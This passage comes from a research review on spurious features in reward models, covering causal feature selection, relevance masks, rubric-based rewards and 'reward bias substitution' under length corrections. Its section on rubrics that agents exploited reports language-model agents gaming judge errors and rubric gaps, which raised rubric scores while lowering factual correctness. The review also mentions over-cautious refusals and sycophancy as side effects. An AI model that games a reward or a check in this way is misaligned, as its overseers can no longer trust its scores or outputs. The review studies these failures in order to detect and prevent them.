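Fokoué also suggests randomly assigning response templates that fix the format independently of content. This would be an intervention on format, and comparing people's ratings of the same content in different templates would show directly how much format matters to them.

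### From short lists to pixels and text

Each additional input doubles the number of possible subsets. The three main tasks that Tien and colleagues studied have 13 to 42 inputs, so they have between 8,192 and about 4.4 trillion subsets. De Haan and colleagues avoid testing every subset by estimating one weight per input, which assumes that each input's effect on the total reward is roughly the same whichever others are present. Redundant inputs violate this assumption. For example, removing either the joint angles or the gripper's position may do little harm, but removing both may ruin the policy.

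Pixels and text don't come as a list of meaningful inputs to select from. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance even without the added nuisance. Causes and nuisances also have to be in separate numbers. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a random rotation, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The entries of a language reward model's hidden vector may mix content with style in the same way. Engineers can still intervene on the text itself, as Srivastava and colleagues do when they rewrite one attribute of an answer, but this changes the training pairs instead of selecting inputs.

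Most of the direct evidence for causal selection concerns policies, not reward models. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing it on reward models. They planted spurious features, learned a neural reward and trained agents on it, but they selected which comparisons to use and did not remove any inputs. In the 2026 robot studies, the learned rewards were weighted sums of listed features, and Fokoué's simulation did not include training an agent. Even perfect selection may not be enough. When Tien and colleagues deleted every distractor by hand, it helped greatly in Reacher but not clearly in Feeding.

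If the available inputs all leave out something that affects people's judgements, such as the user's purpose, no choice among them is enough. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts and patients, even an experiment that varied only the jargon in an answer would measure the average effect of jargon across both groups.

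## Does it help when people say which inputs matter?

When someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the choice doesn't reveal whether size or colour decided it. If the person adds "because it's larger", engineers also learn which input mattered. A two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, whereas a relevance mask, which marks each input as relevant or irrelevant, can carry one bit per input.

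### Comparing options feature by feature

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use the example of choosing mushrooms, each described by six features such as colour, smell and weight. The reward is a weighted sum, R(a) = Σⱼ θⱼRⱼ(aⱼ), where Rⱼ scores the mushroom's value for feature j and θⱼ is the feature's weight. A person picks the better mushroom overall, and then the one with the better colour, the better smell and so on. Training minimises

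$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{overall}}+\beta\sum_j L_j,$$

where every term is a Bradley–Terry loss. L_overall compares the two mushrooms' total rewards, and Lⱼ compares only their scores for feature j. A β of 0.5 worked best.

The feature comparisons show which values a person likes, but not how much each feature matters to them. Someone may like red better than blue and still not care what colour a toy box is. Peng and colleagues also ask people to describe the features that mattered, and treat the unmentioned ones as irrelevant. This inference is "pragmatic" in the linguistic sense, because it goes beyond the speaker's literal words. If the person names only size, they should still prefer the larger box after the two boxes swap colours. The method adds the swapped pair to the training data, which supplies the missing comparison between a large blue box and a small red one.

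In a linear model, these swaps remove all the weight on colour. Each original pair and its copy have the same difference in size and opposite differences in colour. The winner's lead in colour therefore averages zero and doesn't covary with its lead in size, which closes both channels that Moya and colleagues described. The result doesn't depend on their approximation. Reversing the sign of the colour weight only exchanges the originals with their copies, so the total loss stays the same. If the loss has a single minimum, the colour weight there must be zero.

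With five unmentioned features, swapping their values between the two options in every combination turns one pair into as many as 32. Giving those features any possible value could generate far more data, but that would assume they never matter. Someone choosing between two equally sturdy boxes may care about sturdiness but has no reason to mention it. Swapping equal values changes nothing, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore sturdiness. Swapping can still mislead the model if the larger box is also slightly sturdier and the person mentions only size, their main reason. The swaps then balance sturdiness as well as colour, and the model learns to ignore both.

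With simulated users, combining feature comparisons and swaps produced an accurate reward from fewer examples than using either alone, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues also tested the method on choosing flights, using descriptions that real people wrote for an earlier study. GPT-4 converted each description into a mask over eight features, and the method again beat ordinary comparisons.

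They then recruited 36 people online, 12 for each type of question, and asked each of them 30 questions about mushrooms. The full method again did best. However, the researchers had given the participants a reward function and taught them to calculate scores from it, so nobody had to work out their own reasons. People who made feature comparisons without descriptions found the task harder and took longer than those who only picked mushrooms. People who did both showed no significant difference from those who only picked mushrooms, although they had the most to do. Groups of 12 are probably too small to measure the extra burden.

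### A mask over 19 inputs

Masked IRL, a method by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, learns a reward model from demonstrations in which a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The model's 19 inputs are the gripper's three coordinates and nine rotation entries, three coordinates each for the person and the laptop, and the table's height. The model also receives an instruction ℓ, such as "Stay away from the laptop", so that one model can serve many preferences.

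GPT-4o converts the instruction into a mask m, with 1 for relevant inputs and 0 for the rest. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training adds λ times the following penalty to the maximum-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\Big|r\big(s^{(j)}\mid\ell\big)-r(s\mid\ell)\Big|.$$

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to input j. The penalty is zero if changing the irrelevant inputs, one at a time, never changes the score.

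For a linear reward, adding ε to input j changes the score by wⱼε, so the average penalty per state is |wⱼ|/2. The masking loss is then a lasso penalty that applies only to the inputs marked irrelevant. If redness and size match in every demonstration, any split of the weight between them fits equally well, and even a tiny penalty on redness moves all the weight to size.

A simpler approach is to set the inputs marked irrelevant to zero. But if the mask wrongly marks size as irrelevant, the reward then cannot depend on size at all. With the penalty, training can still put weight on size if size and redness differ in some demonstrations. If the two always match, the demonstrations cannot correct the mask's error, and all the weight goes to redness.

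Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared the penalty and deletion with language conditioning, which gives the model the instruction but no mask. Their simulated users' preferences depended on up to five features, such as the mug's distance from the laptop, in 242 possible combinations. They measured how often each model picked the better of two trajectories. With correct masks, both approaches beat language conditioning. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still beat language conditioning.

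Deletion needed up to 33% more demonstrations to match Masked IRL, and language conditioning needed 4.7 times as many on average. The paper's abstract, however, gives 4.7 as a maximum. It also reports a performance gain of up to 15%, which the results section doesn't link to a particular comparison.

The researchers also tested ambiguous instructions that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). To clarify them, GPT-5 compared each demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, "Stay away" probably refers to the table. The results table lists the accuracy of the resulting masks for six preferences, each about a single feature.

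| Instruction | Inputs marked relevant that really were | Relevant inputs that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100.0% |
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o's only mistakes were keeping some distractors, which is safer than removing a causal feature. Clarification removed many distractors but also some relevant inputs, presumably when GPT-5 guessed the wrong object. GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a 21.4% higher win rate than language conditioning with ambiguous ones, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of masking and clarification. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, which they could identify only because they knew the intended instructions.

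Two experts guided a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. Each reward model then chose from a fixed set of test trajectories. Masked IRL's shortfall in true reward, relative to the best available choice, was 59.4% smaller than language conditioning's when the masks were correct, and 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks. This test doesn't show what an agent would do if it could search freely for high scores. The penalty changes inputs by at most one unit, so it may not prevent failures like the spinning arm in Reacher, which reached joint speeds far outside the training data.

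### Making the reason explain the preference

A mask needs a list of inputs with separate meanings, which images don't provide. ReCouPLe, which Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses directions in an embedding instead. An encoder learns to turn each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ). A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. The reward is φ(τ)·θ, which the method splits into two parts:

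$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel},\qquad r=\underbrace{\phi_{\parallel}\cdot\theta}_{r_{\parallel}}+\underbrace{\phi_{\perp}\cdot\theta}_{r_{\perp}}.$$

For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (2, 1). A trajectory with φ = (3, 4) gets 6 points from the part along the reason and 4 from the rest. A trajectory with φ = (1, 5) gets 2 points from the part along the reason and 5 from the rest. The first trajectory therefore leads by 4 points along the reason and trails by 1 point from the rest.

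Training combines three losses:

- The reason loss is the Bradley–Terry loss computed from r∥ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the preference.
- The consistency loss limits what the rest of the reward can explain. A strict version penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories. A looser version uses −log σ(Δr∥ − Δr⊥), where Δ is the preferred trajectory's lead, and adds an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward.
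- The ratio loss penalises the model when r∥ makes up more than a set fraction of the reward's magnitude, so that r⊥ doesn't disappear altogether.

These losses don't guarantee that the direction ψ represents size. If the larger cube is always red, the encoder could represent redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" and still minimize all three losses. Training on a second task, where the larger cube is always blue, can rule this out. Because "the cube is larger" is the reason given in both tasks, redness can't explain both sets of preferences unless the encoder also identifies the task.

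In the colour-swap experiment, the larger cube was red in the picking-up and pulling tasks and blue in the placing and pushing tasks. After training, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues swapped the colours. The table shows how many pairs each reward model then ranked correctly. In every row but the first, the models learned two tasks together, either picking and placing from lists of state variables or picking and pushing from images.

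| Training method | Picking, states | Placing, states | Picking, images | Pushing, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Two tasks, reason as an extra comparison | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |

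The abstract claims up to 1.5 times the accuracy, which matches the 82.0% and 54.0% for picking from states. Compared with two-task training without reasons, the factor is 1.4. The gain was larger with images, where an ordinary model scored 16.7% because it mostly followed colour. The "extra comparison" method adapts Peng and colleagues' approach by adding a Bradley–Terry loss on φ·ψ, but it does not stop the rest of the reward from using colour. Removing the consistency loss from ReCouPLe had a similar effect, lowering average accuracy on swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6%.

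When trained on all four tasks with image inputs, the strict version was at least 96% accurate on every task. With state inputs, its accuracy fell to 77.3% on picking. On pulling, it was 86.0% accurate, slightly below the 86.7% of an ordinary single-task model.

Reasons helped even when most pairs lacked one. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, the strict version ranked 78.3% of picking pairs correctly. With 200 pairs per task, it reached 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for two-task training without reasons with 2,000.

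However, every test of ReCouPLe on swapped colours, including one with background colour as the distractor, combined tasks with opposite pairings. Ordinary training on the same tasks included that contrast but benefited little from it, so the reasons clearly helped. But these experiments don't show that a reason would help in the original example, where every pair comes from one task and the large box is always red.

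To test transfer, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained on three simulated tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall to a goal. They then tested the reward on lifting the puck to a goal without a wall. The strict version ranked 66.3% of the new task's pairs correctly and the looser version 62.7%, compared with 54.7% for multi-task training without reasons. The test had only 100 pairs, so the difference between the two versions means little. These accuracies are at most 1.2 times that of training without reasons. The abstract's "2x" refers to the performance of policies trained for the new task, which the paper shows in a graph without giving the success rates.

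### Written criteria for language and image models

For a chatbot, people can say what matters by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Padding shouldn't raise this reward unless it helps the answer meet a criterion.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do better with a rubric and whether it matters who writes it. They selected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often judges from early 2026 or earlier agreed with people's preferences.

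| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with the experts' criteria than with their own. Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts'. Generating more rubrics didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed near 57% however many rubrics it generated, but was 75.4% with just two of the experts' criteria.

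In one case, a user asked about the savings on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-generated rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. A language model's guess about what matters is therefore a poor substitute for a person's statement of it, at least on pairs this difficult.

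Correct criteria don't guarantee correct judgements either. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code snippet the rubric required, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In the opposite case, which *R-Align* (2026) calls "spurious correctness", a reward model picks the right answer for unsound reasons, and preference labels alone can't reveal the fault.

Engineers can reduce a reward model's reliance on spurious features by training it on people's explanations. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a model when its critique of an answer resembles a human critique. The similarity measure is only 85.71% accurate, and good human critiques are expensive to collect. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts reusable criteria from human critiques and applies them to data that contain only preferences. It reports consistent improvements on seven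 benchmarks and in the policies trained with its rewards.

Some methods, such as Crome by Srivastava and colleagues, produce criteria without asking people for their reasons. In the image-scoring method of Kao and colleagues, a vision-language model is given pairs of images that people have already judged and generates rules that would explain their choices. A judge model scores each image under each rule, and a lasso-penalised regression keeps the rules that best predict the choices. This is feature selection with sentences as the features. The sentences make the reward easier to inspect. The HPSv3-trained generator had also added an unrequested person to the picture of a chef's hat, which did not happen with the rule-based reward. But a rule, like redness, can predict people's choices without being the reason for them.

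### Rubrics that agents exploited

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used automatically generated rubrics from a dataset to train a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models that took no part in training checked the results.

Some of the gains came from errors by the judge used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini, as the training judge, had newly credited since the previous check. In medicine, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With a more accurate judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

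The second problem lay in the rubrics themselves, so a better judge didn't solve it. The three stronger models compared medical answers from the original model with those from the model trained using the more accurate judge. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The comparison relies on language models' judgements, but such judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is hard to explain as a bias.

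The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria that check whether claims are true or something is absent. After training, the model met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they ran each configuration only once.

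The result shows that it can be dangerous to assume that whatever a person doesn't mention is irrelevant. Peng and colleagues' swaps train a reward model to ignore anything the person leaves out. A rubric has a similar effect, because the score doesn't change when an agent adds a false claim that no criterion covers. Rubric writers also mostly list what to include. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, 76.1% of the weight is on criteria that check for presence and 22.5% is on criteria that check for correctness or absence.

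Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known biases into a judge. Agents reliably learned to exploit them, which let the researchers identify when the exploitation began. To make exploitation harder, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, but this can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

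### When the stated reason is wrong

People don't always know why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

Wu tested 50 online participants on the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. After participants chose between two responses, Wu showed them their choice on a new page and asked them to justify it. In 200 cases, Wu instead showed them the response they had rejected. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as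 specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that people can give convincing reasons for choices they didn't make, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually wrong. The participants were judging unfamiliar text and could no longer see both responses. Someone who has just picked the larger of two boxes is much less likely to be mistaken about why. Keeping both options on the screen while people explain their choice would prevent this error, and Wu suggests having them state their criteria before they choose.

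Sometimes annotators may have no settled preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often construct their answers on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

A reason can also name something that the inputs don't contain. Suppose a person prefers a box because it is sturdy, but the robot has no measure of sturdiness. A correct relevance mask would then mark no inputs, which could prompt the robot to ask for a new feature. With ReCouPLe, the gap would go unnoticed because every sentence has an embedding. Training would place whatever accompanies sturdiness, perhaps redness, along the direction for "sturdy". Peng and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's words to a robot's inputs is difficult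 in practice, and that swapping a feature such as toxicity between two texts may be hard too.

The robot studies could not test most of these problems. ReCouPLe's preferences and reasons all came from a simulator. The two experts in the Masked IRL study demonstrated preferences they had been given, and Peng and colleagues' participants applied reward functions they had been assigned. RubricBench used criteria from experts, but those experts were not explaining their own choices. Wu collected people's reasons for their own choices but did not train a reward model on them.

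## When one spurious feature is removed, does the model turn to another?

After a reward model has been corrected to stop rewarding length, it may still reward a confident tone or agreement with the user, and an agent will still search for whatever scores highest. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study cases where correcting one bias shifts an optimised agent's behaviour on another, with no gain in true quality. They argue that the usual tests can't detect this because those tests use a fixed set of examples (the audit distribution), while the harm appears in the answers an agent gives after optimisation (the policy-induced distribution).

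### Subtracting one feature

Many corrections estimate how much a reward model relies on a feature and subtract that amount. Let Φ be a list of features, such as length and confidence, and r the model's score. The linear reliance is

$$g=\big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,r],$$

where the averages run over the audit distribution. These are the weights from a least-squares regression of the score on the features. The correction for feature i is

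$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The model's reliance on feature i is then exactly zero on the audit distribution, and its reliance on each of the other features is unchanged. An audit of feature i therefore passes by construction.

For example, suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and correctness, each measured in standard deviations, and people care only about correctness. In the audit set, the three features are normally distributed and unrelated. Subtracting length changes the model's reliance on the three features from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1) and raises the share of pairs it ranks correctly from 70% to 75%, so the correction looks like a complete success.

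The agent starts from a reference model whose answers have different statistics. Its longer answers hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. They are also somewhat more accurate, so length and correctness have a correlation of 0.3. By the optimal-policy formula, training shifts the average answer by Σc/β, where c is the vector of the reward's weights and Σ is the correlation matrix. The table gives this shift from the reference model's average for β = 1.

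| Average after optimisation | Original reward | Length subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The answers get shorter, as intended, but they also become more confident and less correct. Confidence rose even though its weight stayed at 1, because the reward for length had favoured long answers, which tended to hedge. If long answers had been more confident than short ones, removing weight from length would have lowered confidence. In general, the change in confidence is −ρa/β, where a is the weight removed from length and ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers.

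Correctness fell partly because the subtraction narrowed the spread of the scores. Their standard deviation on the audit set dropped from 1.73 to 1.41, and smaller score differences have the same effect as a larger β, so the agent optimised less. If engineers rescale the corrected scores to their original spread, correctness falls only to 1.22, while confidence rises to 1.22. Ranking accuracy doesn't reflect a change of scale, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the rankings.

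### Five outcomes with the same audit

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing an agent optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward. They check whether true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. The table shows how different correlations in the reference model can produce each outcome in the example.

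| Outcome | Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Substitution also includes cases where another spurious feature changes and true reward stays the same. "No effect" refers only to the last two columns, since the answers still get shorter.

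The definition counts changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made answers less flattering would count as redirection, even though most engineers would welcome that change. A result labeled "substitution" should therefore include the direction of the change.

The outcome can also depend on which audit set engineers use to estimate the reliance. In a simulation where the score depended on both one feature and its square, Lamparth and colleagues estimated a reliance of 1.0 from one audit set and −1.4 from another. Subtracting the first estimate led to harmful substitution, and subtracting the second led to contaminated success.

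### What an audit can't establish

The five rows of the table differ only in the reference model. The reward model, the correction, the true reward and the audit set are the same in each, so every score that engineers could compute from the audit set is also the same, even if they know the true reward of every example. This is the idea behind the impossibility theorem of Lamparth and colleagues, who construct four reference models that lead to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Adding more examples or features to the audit doesn't help, because the missing information is about the agent.

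The result is not very surprising, because a test that doesn't involve the agent can't measure something that depends on it. The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, and it requires the audit answers to come from a different distribution than the reference model's. If they come from the reference model and β is known, engineers can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised agent would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when the agent often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives.

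The general framework assumes that rewards are bounded, that no listed feature is an exact combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption is doubtful for text, because a very short answer cannot contain many bullet points. The analysis also assumes that the agent has reached the optimum of the penalised objective, which may not happen in real training.

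A good audit score still makes a good outcome more likely, though it doesn't guarantee one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the optimised policies' results was 0.75 when the system picked the best of several responses and 0.61 with PPO.

A second theorem states that engineers can tell the outcomes apart if they also examine the answers of both optimised agents. This is true almost by definition, because the outcomes are defined by the changes between those agents. The theorem's practical contribution is a list of things to measure: the true reward and every spurious feature that the correction didn't target. Both are hard to measure, because engineers rarely know the true reward and nobody can list every spurious feature.

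### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted λ points from an answer's reward for every 100 tokens. They trained for 600 steps with four random seeds at each of three values of λ, then tested the models' knowledge on TriviaQA, which requires written answers, and MMLU, which is multiple choice.

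| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, the model was more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right, as the chance that a correct answer was stated with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

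It is less certain that confidence replaced length. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and four from higher confidence. The rise in confidence is enough for the label "substitution", but it doesn't explain why the model got more questions wrong. The penalty may have damaged written answers in some other way, in which case overcorrection would account for much of the change. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the reward model rewarded the trained agent for confidence.

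Earlier studies cited in the paper give reason to expect this. They found that language models write longer answers when uncertain, and that reward models give higher scores to answers that state higher confidence. A length penalty would then discourage hedging, as in the example with a correlation of −0.5.

The penalty at λ = 8 also did more than cancel a length bias. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because answers during training could not exceed 256 tokens, but training with λ = 8 made them 22 tokens shorter than before training. At λ = 4, where length ended close to its starting point, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the boundary of statistical significance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, where the penalty overcorrected for length. Even there, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%, and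 the experiment used one reward model, one language model and one set of prompts.

A correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that one will replace the other. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, but in the GRPO experiment, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure did not change significantly. The two measures capture different kinds of sycophancy, so this is only a weak test of the prediction.

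### Two published corrections on five reward models

In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues applied two existing length corrections to five reward models. The first, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The second, a probe by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, finds the direction in the hidden vector that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest out of 64 for each prompt.

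Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But within prompts, where the system chooses between answers, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives these within-prompt correlations for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the answers chosen with the correction to those chosen without it, after adjusting for length.

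| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After probe | Wins with calibration | Wins with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

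Calibration overcorrected on three models and strengthened a fourth model's existing preference for short answers. On grade-school maths problems, it lowered the accuracy of the answers chosen by the RM-RB2 model from 71.5% to 67.9%. The probe did better, probably because it was estimated from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

The experiment confirms that a correction can pass one audit and still fail when the system uses it. It doesn't show substitution, because the researchers tracked no spurious feature besides length. Most of the effects on quality were small. A better-chosen audit, using correlations within prompts, would have revealed the problem with calibration before any selection.

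### How often has anyone shown harmful substitution?

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward model biases and found none with enough evidence to establish success by their definition.

In five works, trying to remove a spurious feature lowered true reward in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence comes from the experiment above. In one of the other three, adding a length penalty to DPO lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45% at one setting. None of the five measured other spurious features in the agent's answers, so the losses could come from a switch to another spurious feature or from overcorrection.

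Twelve works reported better results from optimised agents but tracked too few other features to show whether the model turned to another. They include the papers on RRM, Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty, and Srivastava and colleagues' Crome. The Crome paper did measure refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with an ordinary reward model. The remaining thirteen works, including the one on DIR and the 2025 work of Ng and colleagues, either did not measure the correction's effect on true reward or did not isolate it.

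The review therefore shows that researchers rarely look for substitution, not that substitution is common. The GRPO experiment is the only one in the paper that measured both a rise in another spurious feature and a fall in true quality. In the closest case outside the paper, Miao and colleagues trained an agent with a similar length penalty, and its win rate still declined late in training. They attributed the decline to over-cautious refusals, but they showed these refusals only through examples and did not compare them with those of an unpenalised agent.

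Some side effects are visible without training an agent. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study that reweighted Skywork's preference pairs to reduce style bias. Accuracy on one group of easy safety questions fell by 44 percentage points because the new weights reduced the influence of pairs where a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

### Image classifiers with two shortcuts

Evidence from image classification is stronger. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that training a classifier to ignore one known shortcut made it rely more on another, a problem they compared to whac-a-mole. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reproduces this with bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark usually indicate the class. Correcting only for the watermark lowered the average background score over five runs from 91.9 to 86.2. The two shortcuts may differ in strength. In the *MiMu*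 (2025) experiments, classifiers relied heavily on backgrounds and only weakly on watermarks.

Unlike the reward model in the length example, these classifiers were retrained, which lets a model redistribute its weights, as in the earlier case of the box whose size the robot couldn't see. If length and confidence each have a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, a linear model retrained without length gives confidence a weight of 1.5. Subtracting length from a finished reward model leaves the weight on confidence at 1 and changes only the agent's behaviour.

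When a reward model rewards two spurious features, retraining it without one increases the weight on the other if the two are positively correlated in the training data. Subtracting a penalty for one feature from a fixed reward model's score increases the other feature in the agent's answers if the two are negatively correlated in the reference model's answers. An audit that measures confidence can detect the first problem but not the second. The image results are therefore a reason for concern about remedies that retrain the reward model, but they provide little evidence about subtracting a penalty from a fixed one.

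### How to test a claimed remedy

The following protocol combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with checks that their own GRPO experiment lacked.

1. **List the features in advance.** For a chatbot, include at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and refusals. Decide how large a change in each would matter. A threshold based only on statistical noise would flag trivial changes in a large study and miss serious ones in a small study.
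2. **Choose a separate measure of quality.** It should not share the reward model's biases. Use more than one task, since MMLU alone would have missed the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA.
3. **Train matched agents.** Optimise one against the original reward and one against the corrected reward, with the same starting model, settings and number of seeds. Repeat this with a starting model from a different family. Choosing the best of many answers is a cheaper but weaker test.
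4. **Control for scale.** Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, and repeat the comparison with the two made equal.
5. **Measure the agents' own answers.** Compare quality and every listed feature between the two agents, and also with the model before training. Compute correlations within prompts.
6. **Vary the strength.** If quality falls, apply a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If a weaker version improves on the original reward, the full correction overshot. If none does, it probably removed something useful.
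7. **Check the suspected replacement.** If confidence rises, edit the agent's answers to change only their confidence and see whether the reward model's score changes.
8. **Repeat with another audit set.** If one set has labels from people, use one with labels from a language model, and see whether the correction estimated from it leads to the same outcome.

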